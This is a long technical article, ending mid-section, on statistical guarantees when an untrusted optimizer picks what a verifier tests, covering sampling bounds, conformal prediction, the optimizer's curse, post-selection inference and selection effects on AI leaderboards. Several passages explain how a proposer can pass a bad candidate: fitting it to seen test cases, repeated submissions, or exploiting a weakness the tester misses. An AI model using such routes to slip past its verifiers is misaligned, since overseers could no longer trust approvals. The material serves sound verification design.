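# Statistical testing guarantees when an optimizer chooses what is tested

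## Untrusted proposers and what a sampling test guarantees for a fixed action

A sampling test measures how often an action or a policy goes wrong. A tester draws situations at random, tries the action in each, and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, which is the probability that the action fails in a randomly drawn situation of the same kind. Military laboratories judge the reliability of equipment this way, and machine-learning researchers do much the same when they score a trained model on data it has not seen. The limits rest on elementary probability and need few assumptions. One assumption that is easy to overlook is that the tester chose the action without regard to its results in the test.

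An optimizer breaks that assumption. An optimizer is anything that searches many possibilities for one that scores well, such as a planning program, an engineer trying out settings, or a language model that writes fifty versions of a program and keeps the best. When the search can see the test results, or something correlated with them, it proposes an action partly because that action did well in the test, and the usual limit on the action's failure rate may no longer hold. Statisticians, computer scientists and economists have designed tests that restore a guarantee, and the designs differ because a search can invalidate a test in several ways.

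The proposer is the component, person or program that searches for actions or policies and submits them for approval. Each action or policy it considers or submits is a candidate. A verifier decides, from a proof or from samples, whether to allow the candidate. For example, a verifier might run each candidate 300 times in a simulator, in a newly drawn situation each time, and approve it if no run fails. How much to trust its approvals depends on where the candidates come from, which is easiest to see by first looking at a design that uses no samples.

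### Proofs from an untrusted source

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, described such a design for a hypothetical AI system that can rewrite itself. The system makes one observation $o$ and then takes one action $a$. A function $EU(o,a)$, with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of the action: how good its results are on average, weighted by their probabilities. A fallback policy supplies a default action for every observation. The proposer's part falls to a "suggester", a search program that may be very capable and that nobody fully trusts. It returns either an error or an action together with a formal proof, in a fixed system of axioms such as standard set theory, of the sentence

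$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)),$$

where $\pi_{fb}(o)$ is the fallback action. The verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the system takes action $a$. If it is invalid, or if the suggester returned an error, the system takes the fallback action.

The system is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fallback, provided the axioms prove only true sentences, because it either takes the fallback action or has a proof that $a$ is at least as good. This argument doesn't depend on how the suggester works. Fallenstein and Soares propose "do nothing" as a starting fallback, since doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world. Any improvement on the fallback has to come from the suggester, but the system is safe whether or not the suggester finds one.

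Software engineers already use the same division of labour, in which an untrusted front end produces evidence and a small trusted checker validates it. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces it to LCF, a proof system that Robin Milner described in 1972. Amin's example is a programming language whose rules a program can change while it runs. One proposed change makes a number in the function position multiply its arguments, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. It comes with a proof that existing programs keep their meaning, which the proof checker Lean accepts, and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. Another change would double every numeric result. No such proof exists for it, so the checker rejects it. The proposer can be a person, a language model or a search procedure, and the checker works the same way for all of them.

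A checker can verify a proof from an untrusted suggester because a proof is a finite string of symbols, and the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by the rules. Suppose the suggester went through a million actions, discarded the 999,999 for which it found no proof, and submitted the one that was left. The proof is as good as if the suggester had tried only that action, because under true axioms a false inequality has no proof, however long the search. Test results are different because an unsafe action can have a clean record by chance, and a long enough search will find one that does.

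Some things still need trust even here: the axioms, the checker's own code, and the match between the definition of $EU$ and the world. Search pressure matters for these too. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a machine with inconsistent axioms might approve any policy at all if its suggester happened on a proof that used the inconsistency. (Systems that rewrite themselves on the strength of proofs, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, also run into the Löbian obstacle, the inability of a consistent axiom system of this kind to vouch for itself, but a system that only picks ordinary actions does not.)

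### Why proofs about acts are scarce

Proofs suit programs because a program has an exact meaning. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment. A follow-up report, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), shows how much a proof about even a simple act has to assume. The act is to install a decision-making program at some other point in the world. The first version of the argument needs a proof that this point will then run the program with probability 1. Soares calls this "a very strong requirement" and notes that cosmic rays, unexpected failures, or other agents who want control of the same spot would defeat it in practice.

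The relaxed version allows the installation to fail. The system must then prove that the act is better on average than the fallback, taking possible failure into account. The proof needs the probability that installation fails and the expected utility if it does. Set theory doesn't supply these values, so someone has to measure or assume them, and the conclusion is only as reliable as they are.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in machine learning in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They note that formal reasoning can handle chance, but that the model and the proof are difficult to obtain for a change to a complex learning system. They therefore replace the proof with a statistical certificate, meaning evidence from sampled comparisons that the change improves on the current version, with a stated probability of error. They acknowledge that the certificate establishes less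 than a proof would. It concerns one declared score on one distribution of cases, whereas a Gödel machine's proof would compare the whole future with the change against the whole future without it.

Sampling is attractive because the tester needs no theory of how the action works, only the ability to draw circumstances at random and recognise a failure. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and optimizers complicate what that probability means, so the simple case of a fixed action needs an exact treatment first.

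### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose a candidate is fixed before any test run, and let $p$ be its failure rate. If the runs are independent draws from the same distribution, each passes with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$, this probability is 0.05004 with 298 runs and 0.0495 with 299, so 299 is the smallest number of runs that brings it below 0.05. A higher failure rate makes it even less likely that all 299 runs pass. So after 299 runs without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

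If an action fails 1% of the time, the verifier has a 4.9% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs. Solving $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$ gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.99% on the failure rate. For $n$ runs with no failures, the limit is approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, applies the same rule to other targets. Showing 90% reliability at 95% confidence takes 29 clean runs, since $0.9^{28}$ is 0.0523 and $0.9^{29}$ is 0.0471, or 46 runs if one failure is allowed. The summary at the front of the report swaps the two percentages, giving 29 and 46 as the figures for "95% reliability with 90% confidence". The percentages are not interchangeable, because reliability describes the candidate and confidence describes the test. Showing 95% reliability at 90% confidence takes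 45 clean runs.

The table gives the chance that a candidate passes the 300-run test, for several true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.23% |
| 5% | about 1 in 5 million |

If the allowed level is 1%, a false pass is the approval of a candidate whose true failure rate is above 1%. The lower rows show how rarely any particular bad candidate passes, and the upper rows show how often good candidates fail. A candidate whose failure rate is a tenth of the allowed level still fails the test about a quarter of the time, and the system then has to use the fallback. Stricter limits require proportionally more runs, with 2,995 clean runs for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

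The tester also has to fix the rules of the test beforehand. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. Suppose a tester plans for 300 runs with no failures, sees one failure, and continues to 473 because one failure in 473 would also be acceptable. Each rule alone passes a candidate with a 1% failure rate just under 5% of the time, but combining them this way passes it 7.5% of the time, even if every run is conducted honestly.

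For the 300-run test, the 95% means that, with at least that probability, either the candidate's failure rate is below 1% or the test catches a failure. It is not the probability that an approved candidate is safe. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, explains that the sample average is random, while the true rate is fixed but unknown. If a proposer only ever submits candidates with a failure rate of 2%, the verifier will approve about one submission in 430. Every approval will be a false pass, even though the test's guarantee still holds.

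### Scores, Hoeffding's inequality and PAC

Many tests return a number instead of a pass or a failure, such as the fraction of a route a vehicle completes. Hoeffding's inequality covers independent scores that lie between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average exceeds the average in the sample by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

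At $n = 300$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this is 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points. To bound the error in both directions, a tester replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$, which gives 7.8 points. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so lowering the one-sided bound to 1 point takes 14,979 runs.

Seven points looks feeble next to the 1% that the same 300 runs gave a moment ago. The reason is that Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for the most variable scores possible, those that behave like a fair coin, and a candidate that hardly ever fails is nothing like a coin. *The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* also gives a sharper inequality that takes this into account. It measures the distance between the observed failure fraction $\hat p$ and the true rate $p$ by

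$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p \,\|\, p) = \hat p \ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p},$$

and limits this distance to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. When the sample contains no failures the distance is just $-\ln(1-p)$, and solving for $p$ gives 0.99%, the same limit as the direct count. With three failures in 300 runs Hoeffding allows a true rate of up to 8.1%, and the sharper inequality only 3.1%.

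Learning theorists call guarantees of this shape "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 25 Generalization Bound*, spells the phrase out as

$$P\big[\,|E_{in}(h) - E_{out}(h)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $h$ is the rule under test, $E_{in}$ its error on the sample and $E_{out}$ its error on the whole population. "Approximately" is $\varepsilon$, the error one puts up with, and "probably" is $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample. For 300 runs and the two-sided Hoeffding bound, $\varepsilon$ is 0.078 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Note that $h$ appears inside the probability as a fixed object. The formula quietly assumes that someone chose it before drawing the sample.

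### Conformal prediction for the next case

Sometimes a verifier needs a forecast about one case more than a failure rate. Suppose a model predicts how far a vehicle will travel before it stops, and the verifier allows a manoeuvre only if the vehicle will very probably stop short of an obstacle. For this, the verifier needs an interval with known coverage rather than a single predicted distance. Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true distance.

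Conformal prediction puts such an interval around the output of any predictive model. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, gives the variant that practitioners use most, split conformal prediction, in these steps:

1. Fit the model on one set of data.
2. Take separate calibration data, that is, past cases with known outcomes, and compute for each a score that measures how wrong the model was. The distance between prediction and outcome will do.
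3. Sort the $n$ scores and pick the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate.
4. For the new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that score.

With 99 calibration scores and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the position is the 90th, and the interval has at least 90% coverage.

The proof ranks the new case's score, which is still unknown, together with the other 99. If the hundred cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order, and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its rank is therefore at most 90, counting from the smallest, with probability 90/100. This happens exactly when the new score does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, which is when the interval contains the truth. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction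 for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that the test point has "no special status amongst the calibration data".

The $n+1$ in the formula accounts for the new case's place in the ranking. With 100 scores, the rule picks the 91st, because the 90th would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. With only 8 scores, the rule requires a ninth that does not exist, so the method correctly returns an interval of infinite width.

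Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. It holds for independent draws from one distribution, for draws without replacement from a finite pool, and for mixtures, where a condition is picked at random and then shared by all the draws. The 300-run test needs independence. Suppose a simulator picks the weather once per session, half the sessions are stormy, and the candidate always fails in a storm and never in calm air. Its overall failure rate is 50%, yet it passes 300 runs in one session with probability one half. The runs are exchangeable, so the rank argument still applies, but it supports a weaker claim. If exactly one of 301 runs fails, the failure is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability of 300 clean runs followed directly by a failure is at most 1/301. This bound applies only to the next run in the same session.

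Conformal coverage holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model gets wide intervals. However, the model and the score must not depend on the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that if someone calibrates on the training cases, the intervals come out too narrow, because the model has adapted to those cases and its errors on them are too small. The guarantee is also only an average over calibration sets and new cases. If a fifth of all roads are wet, an interval that is always right on dry roads and right half the time on wet ones has 90% coverage, but a driver on a wet road gets only 50%. The problem is worse when an optimizer picks the road, since it may pick wet roads more often.

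### From each candidate to the chosen one

With several candidates, the basic tool is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the events are not independent. Suppose someone lists $M$ candidates before testing begins. If each bad candidate has at most a $\delta/M$ chance of passing, then the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most $\delta$.

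The number of runs each candidate needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With a limit of 1% and an overall $\delta$ of 5%, a single candidate needs 299 clean runs, each candidate on a list of a thousand needs 986, and each on a list of a million needs 1,673. The thousand candidates can all share the same 986 test situations. Once the bound holds for the whole list at the same time, the proposer may look at all the results and choose freely among the candidates that passed.

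The verifier with 300 runs has no such protection. Write $S$ for the 300 test runs and $p(a)$ for the true failure rate of candidate $a$. The test guarantees that

$$\text{for every } a \text{ with } p(a) > 0.01:\quad P_S(a \text{ passes on } S) \le 0.05.$$

Now let $\hat a$ be the candidate that the proposer actually submits, after whatever data it has seen. Anyone who relies on the verifier needs

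$$P_S\big(p(\hat a) > 0.01 \text{ and } \hat a \text{ passes on } S\big) \le 0.05.$$

The formulas look alike but treat the candidate differently. The test's guarantee fixes the candidate before the runs are drawn, while in the user's requirement the candidate is inside the probability and may vary with the runs. If $\hat a$ is independent of $S$, the guarantee implies the requirement, since we can treat the choice as already made. If $\hat a$ depends on $S$, the implication fails, and it can fail completely.

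In a mild case, a proposer has a thousand candidates, each with a failure rate of 2%, twice the allowed level. It runs the 300-run test separately on each and submits one that had no failures, together with its record. Each candidate had only a 0.23% chance of passing, far below the 5% that the test tolerates, but the chance that at least one of the thousand passes is 90%.

In the extreme case, a proposer that has seen the test situations can always pass with a bad candidate, even though the test is certain to catch each bad candidate fixed in advance. Suppose each candidate is a lookup table that behaves correctly in 300 listed situations and fails in all others. If situations vary continuously, the chance that a new test of 300 situations draws only the listed ones is zero, so the test is certain to catch any table written beforehand. But for every set of 300 test situations there is a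 table that passes, and a proposer that has seen the situations can write it.

Wu and colleagues define a certificate so that its error probability must hold conditionally on the entire history that led to the candidate, including earlier tests and the proposer's own screening. A union bound over attempts then limits the chance of ever adopting a change that does not improve the system. In one simulation without this rule, a program repeatedly proposed changes to a numerical integration routine and adopted any change that did better than the current version on eight sampled tasks. After forty rounds, 76.5% of 2,000 runs had adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. Part of this figure reflects the very weak evidence that eight tasks provide at each step, and the rest comes from repetition.

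The gap between the test's guarantee and the user's requirement opens in these ways:

- A proposer that picks the best scorer among many candidates picks partly for luck, so the winner's score overstates its quality, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.
- Each new submission after a rejection brings another chance of a false pass.
- When a verifier reuses the same test cases and reports the results, the proposer can fit its next candidate to those cases.
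- A search may head for actions or situations unlike any in the test or calibration data, where the sample carries little information.
- A proposer who knows of a weakness that the tester does not, and who gains from approval, can submit a candidate precisely because the test is likely to miss the weakness.
- Where a simulator departs from reality, a search for high simulated scores tends to settle on candidates that profit from the departure.
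- A failure that strikes once in a hundred thousand runs will almost always leave 300 runs clean, even when everyone chose the candidate in good faith, and it can still matter if the system acts a million times.

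## Why the best-scoring candidate is worse than its score

The optimizer's curse inflates the winner's score even when the proposer has measured every candidate fairly. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that it needs almost no assumptions. In auctions, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Economists call this related effect the winner's curse, and many later papers use that name for both.

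Suppose candidate $i$ has true value $\mu_i$ and score $V_i$, and each score is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test $V_i$ would average out at $\mu_i$. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the one with the highest true value. Then $V_w \ge V_b$, because $w$ won, and $\mu_w \le \mu_b$, because $b$ is the best. Subtracting gives

$$V_w - \mu_w \ge V_b - \mu_b.$$

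The choice of $b$ doesn't depend on the test, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value, and it must therefore average at least zero. Its average is above zero if any other candidate has some chance of outscoring $b$.

In Smith and Winkler's example, three alternatives are all worth exactly 0, and their scores carry normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment for someone who takes it at face value is 0.85. The disappointment grows with the number of candidates, to about 1.5 for 10 worthless candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. It grows slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ for $M$ candidates, and extra testing can offset the growth. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 about doubles the disappointment,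 and about 4.4 times as many runs per candidate would bring it back to its level for 10 candidates.

The same thing happens with the 300 simulated runs. If 100 candidates all fail 5% of the time, each should show about 15 failures in 300 runs, but the lowest count among the 100 averages 6.5, an apparent failure rate of 2.2%. A proposer can report that rate accurately as a measurement even though the candidate's true failure rate is 5%.

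### What exactly is too high

When the candidates differ in quality, the winner is more often the truly best one and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced, but they got the numbers wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of picking the best |
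|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

They attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model. The old figures closely match the difference between the winning score and the value of the *best* alternative, but a decision maker's disappointment depends on the value of the *chosen* one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the winner's overestimate relative to its own true value equals its overestimate relative to the best candidate's value plus the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best candidate. At a gap of 1.0, the overestimate relative to the best candidate's value is 0.22 and the regret is 0.32, so the winner's overestimate relative to its own value is 0.54.

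Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the forecast and that the decision to pick the top scorer may still be fine. Independently of Smith and Winkler, he and two colleagues had studied decision trees in which someone picks the option with the higher estimated payoff at each branch and then averages those payoffs. The average overstates what the whole tree is worth. A planning program that values a long plan by assuming the best-looking action at every step also overestimates, and the errors can add up.

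### Shrinking the winning score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the scores, the tester writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true values of candidates like these. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, then the expected true value of a candidate with score $V_i$ is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V_i - m).$$

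The formula pulls each score toward the average, by more when the noise is large compared with the real differences. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose 100 candidates have true values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, and the highest of them averages $2.51 \times \sqrt 2$, or about 3.5. By the formula, the winner's true value averages half that, about 1.8. The search still helped, since a candidate picked at random would average 0. With 10,000 candidates, the top score averages 5.4 and the winner's true value 2.7, so a longer search finds a better candidate but overstates its value by a larger absolute amount.

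Choosing the winner by score adds no further bias to the shrunken value, because the formula gives the average true value given the scores, and the scores determine the winner. Selection can bias the raw score, which is unbiased only in the sense that it is right on average for a given true value.

### Wrong priors, uneven noise and freak scores

All this depends on the prior. If the true values in the example had variance 0.25 and the tester still assumed 1, the top score would average 2.8. The tester would expect a true value of 1.4 on average, but the actual average would be 0.56. The tester could notice the error, though, because the variance of the scores would be about 1.25 instead of 2. *Empirical Bayes* methods use the spread of all the scores to estimate the prior.

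The shape of the prior also matters, and is harder to estimate. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. The mean is then 0.1 and the variance 0.99, so a fitted normal prior is almost the same as before. If one of the hundred candidates is good, it scores about 10 and the formula cuts this to about 5, though the candidate is worth 10. In 37% of searches, no candidate is good. The top score then averages 2.5, and the formula gives an estimate of 1.3 for a candidate worth nothing.

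This also goes wrong in simulations based on real data. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, used estimates of how much children from poorer families earn as adults, depending on the neighbourhood they grew up in, and selected the most promising neighbourhoods in each of 50 US metropolitan areas. Empirical Bayes intervals with a normal prior contained the true value for the selected neighbourhoods from as little as 1% of the time in some areas to over 80% in others. Coverage was on average worse where a normal distribution fitted worse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a method for companies that run many online experiments. It gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor instead of a common one, which reduces the dependence on the prior but does not remove it.

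When some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the ranking. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, suppose one candidate scored 3 on a handful of runs, with noise variance 9, and another scored 2 on many runs, with noise variance 0.25. Their expected true values are 0.3 and 1.6. Picking by raw score favours poorly tested candidates, and a search over thousands will keep selecting them. If the noise is the same for every candidate, shrinkage corrects the forecast but leaves the order unchanged.

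The worst case is heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Scoring bugs are a plausible source. Under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for such noise, the largest error among $M$ candidates grows like the cube root of $M$, so every tenfold increase in search roughly doubles it. Past some point, a higher score then lowers a candidate's expected true value. With a normal prior of variance 1 and noise from the Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails, a candidate that scores 10 has an expected true value of only about 0.2, because a huge error is far more likely than a true value near 10. The formula for normal noise would give 5.

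### Intervals for the winner

A tester who doesn't trust any prior can use a confidence interval instead, but ordinary ones fail badly here. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 100 equally good candidates 2,000 times and found that a standard 90% interval around the winner's score contained the true value in 0.85% of the simulations. The whole interval is too high whenever the winner's score is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true value, and with 100 equally good candidates, at least one score nearly always is.

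One repair is to widen every candidate's interval until all the intervals hold at once, then report the winner's. Andrews and colleagues call this projection, and others call it simultaneous inference. For 95% coverage with independent errors, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side for a single candidate, 2.80 for 10, 3.47 for 100 and 4.05 for 1,000. Like the union bound, this method remains valid whichever candidate on the list the proposer chooses, so it is useful when nobody trusts the proposer. But the interval is just as wide when one candidate is far ahead of the rest and selection did no harm.

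Intervals that are reliable on average can be much less reliable when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues gave one candidate a true value of 4 and the others 0, and built simultaneous 90% intervals. These contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall. In the rare cases where an inferior candidate won, they contained its true value only 81% of the time, and ordinary intervals never did.

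They therefore argue for *conditional* coverage, which has to hold separately for each candidate that might win. The winner must have beaten the runner-up, so if the runner-up scored $l$, the winner's score behaves like a normal draw with everything below $l$ cut off. The interval contains every true value for which the observed score would not be unusually high or low for such a draw.

When the winner is far ahead, the cut-off hardly matters and the interval is nearly the ordinary one. When the race is close, the interval explodes. Let the winner score 2.6, with noise of standard deviation 1:

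- The ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 4.56.
- If the runner-up scored 0.6, the conditional interval runs from 0.23 to 4.56.
- If the runner-up scored 2.5, it runs from about −34 to 3.6.

The −34 follows from taking the victory as given, though it looks absurd. A candidate with a true value of −10 or −30 would almost never reach 2.5, but if it did, its score would be just above 2.5, where the winner's score is. The tiny margin is then nearly all the evidence left, and it barely limits how bad the candidate might be. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average length of such intervals is infinite. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows the same problem using p-values, where a small value means strong evidence that a candidate is better than nothing. At level 0.1, the conditional test accepts the winner only if its p-value is below a tenth of the next smallest.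 P-values of 0.001 and 0.005 would each be strong evidence alone, but a winner at 0.001 fails the test when the next smallest is 0.005.

Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid. They use a small part of the allowed error, say 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, to build a very wide simultaneous interval. They then use the rest for the conditional calculation, assuming that the true value lies inside that interval. The result can never be longer than the wide interval. In the close race above, with 10 candidates, its lower end can't fall below about −0.9. The 2021 version of *Inference on Winners* compares cases with 2, 10 and 50 policies. With 50, the hybrid had a shorter median length than projection at every setting tried.

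The hybrid guarantees coverage only on average over possible winners. When a much inferior candidate wins by a fluke, its interval can miss the true value almost every time. The 300-run verifier must give a false pass at most 5% of the time, which is also an average over whatever candidates turn up, so the hybrid's guarantee may be enough for it. But someone deciding about one particular winner has more reason to want the conditional guarantee.

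In real data, the correction can be large or negligible. In the neighbourhood study, the ordinary estimate was that the selected areas raised children's adult incomes by 12.25 percentile points, with intervals 1.13 points wide on average. The hybrid gave 10.27 points and a width of 3.58, and the conditional method 8.19 points and a width of 21.46. JOBSTART, a US job-training programme, had done little at 12 of its 13 sites but raised earnings by more than $6,500 in San Jose. The Labor Department then tried to reproduce the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where the effect was −$1,135. San Jose's lead was so large that the hybrid and conditional corrections barely changed its estimate. Andrews and colleagues therefore conclude that selection alone cannot explain the failure, so something about the places or the programme must have differed.

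A simpler fix is to choose the candidate using one half of the data and measure it on the other. In simulations based on JOBSTART, this lowered the average effect of the chosen site by over 25%, because choices based on half the data are less accurate.

### Choosing with a little randomness

Several papers from 2026 attack the close-race problem by changing the selection. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, pick the winner at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the score:

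$$P(\text{pick } j) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{V_j}{t\, s}\right),$$

where $s$ measures the spread of the scores and $t$ sets the amount of randomness. The user states how much score to give up on average, as a fraction $q$ of the spread, and setting $t = q/\ln M$ keeps the loss within that limit.

Randomizing the selection works because it removes the sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score. A candidate slightly behind its rival could still have won, so a narrow win still leaves evidence for the test to use. The tester sets the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly, and a formula gives the correction. In one example with normal data, the older conditional intervals were 496% longer than the new ones, and the randomized choice was nearly as good as picking the top scorer. The method also works for non-normal data if the samples are large.

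*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) develops a related approach. When the true effects are near zero, its randomized estimators have the lowest error rates, and the classical estimator is extremely biased.

In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected score did best when the treatments differed a lot, and cross-fitting, a form of repeated data splitting, did best when they were alike. They found the hybrid intervals needlessly wide and propose an adaptive procedure instead. Methods built on conditioning also require a known selection rule, which is a problem when the proposer is untrusted. If the proposer tried things in an unrecorded order and stopped when a result looked good, there is no rule to condition on. Simultaneous intervals and fresh data don't require one.

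### Leaderboards

Public rankings of AI models are an example of the curse, with many entrants, small differences between them and only a few hundred test questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, which scores systems by the share of 500 software-engineering tasks they complete. The paper's snapshot of the ranking, from early 2026, has 173 entries, with the top two tied at 79.2%.

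To estimate the exaggeration, they redrew smaller sets of tasks (268 at a time) from the 500, ranked all the entries again on each set, and recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. The average excess, rescaled to 500 tasks, is the correction. Smaller sets are needed because the ordinary resampling method, which redraws 500 tasks, fails when entries are nearly tied. They kept each task's results together, which preserves the tendency of models to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

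Correction lowers the leaders' score by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. A single 79.2% score on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so if 13 equally good entries had independent errors, the top score would be about 3 points too high. The correction is probably smaller in large part because the entries share the same tasks, and an easy set of tasks raises every score without helping any one entry win. Still, the correction is larger than the median rise in the top score in 2025, which was 0.8 points. The top score rose 13 times that year, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

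The ranking is less certain than the scores. Across the redrawn sets, the two leaders finished first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry did so 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues group entries whose plausible ranks overlap. The leading group has 13 members when the ranges capture 80% of each entry's finishes, and it grows to 15, 24 and 29 members at 90%, 95% and 99%.

Across 14 benchmarks, the same analysis lowered the top score by more than 1 point on seven and put more than one entry in the leading group on 12. The largest correction, 3.86 points, was on a LiveBench test of instruction following with 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models are in the leading group. Halving the exaggeration in the top score takes about four times as many tasks.

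The correction works reasonably well. When Xu and colleagues ranked entries on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half, it reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. But it can subtract too much. In a simulated contest between two models that were 10 points apart, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, and the correction subtracted 0.18.

It also has to account for all the entries. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that this condition failed on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Some companies could test many private versions there and publish only the one they preferred. Meta was testing 27 in March 2025, before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks.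 Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, as they disclose.

To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

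Singh and colleagues also simulated a company that tests many versions, but they report inconsistent gains. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. The simulated versions also differ in true quality, so part of any gain comes from finding a better model, not from exaggeration. The experiment with identical copies is cleaner evidence of exaggeration, although it has only two data points.

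Readers of the published table can hardly correct for this kind of selection. When a company withdraws 26 results, the one that remains looks like a single honest attempt. Simultaneous intervals require the number of candidates, and empirical Bayes methods also require the losers' scores. Shrinkage with a prior fixed in advance requires neither, but the correction is only as good as the prior. Singh and colleagues therefore ask the site to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for instance at three. Even with a full record, readers could correct only for luck. A company that studies the votes and adjusts its next version to them is fitting the model to the test, and its scores can drift from real quality by much more than chance would explain.

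## Testing a committed candidate on fresh samples

Testing a committed candidate on fresh samples is the simplest protection against lucky winners, and it also protects against candidates fitted to the test. The proposer can search without limit on one set of data, but must then commit to a single candidate. The verifier then draws new test samples, which the proposer had no access to, and counts the failures. When both sets come from one pool of data, statisticians call the method sample splitting.

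### Why the guarantee returns

Let $T$ stand for everything the proposer saw during its search, including any random numbers it used, and let $S$ be the 300 fresh runs. The guarantee for a fixed candidate carries over in four steps:

1. Suppose the search data took some particular value $t$. The search then ends in one particular candidate, $\hat a(t)$.
2. The verifier drew $S$ independently of $T$, so $S$ has the same distribution whatever $t$ was.
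3. Given $T=t$, the candidate is therefore as fixed as one written down before any testing. If its failure rate is above 1%, it passes with probability at most 0.05. If its failure rate is 1% or lower, approving it is not a false pass.
4. The limit holds for every $t$, so it also holds on average:

$$P\big(p(\hat a) > 0.01 \text{ and } \hat a \text{ passes on } S\big) = E_T\Big[P\big(p(\hat a) > 0.01 \text{ and } \hat a \text{ passes on } S \mid T\big)\Big] \le 0.05.$$

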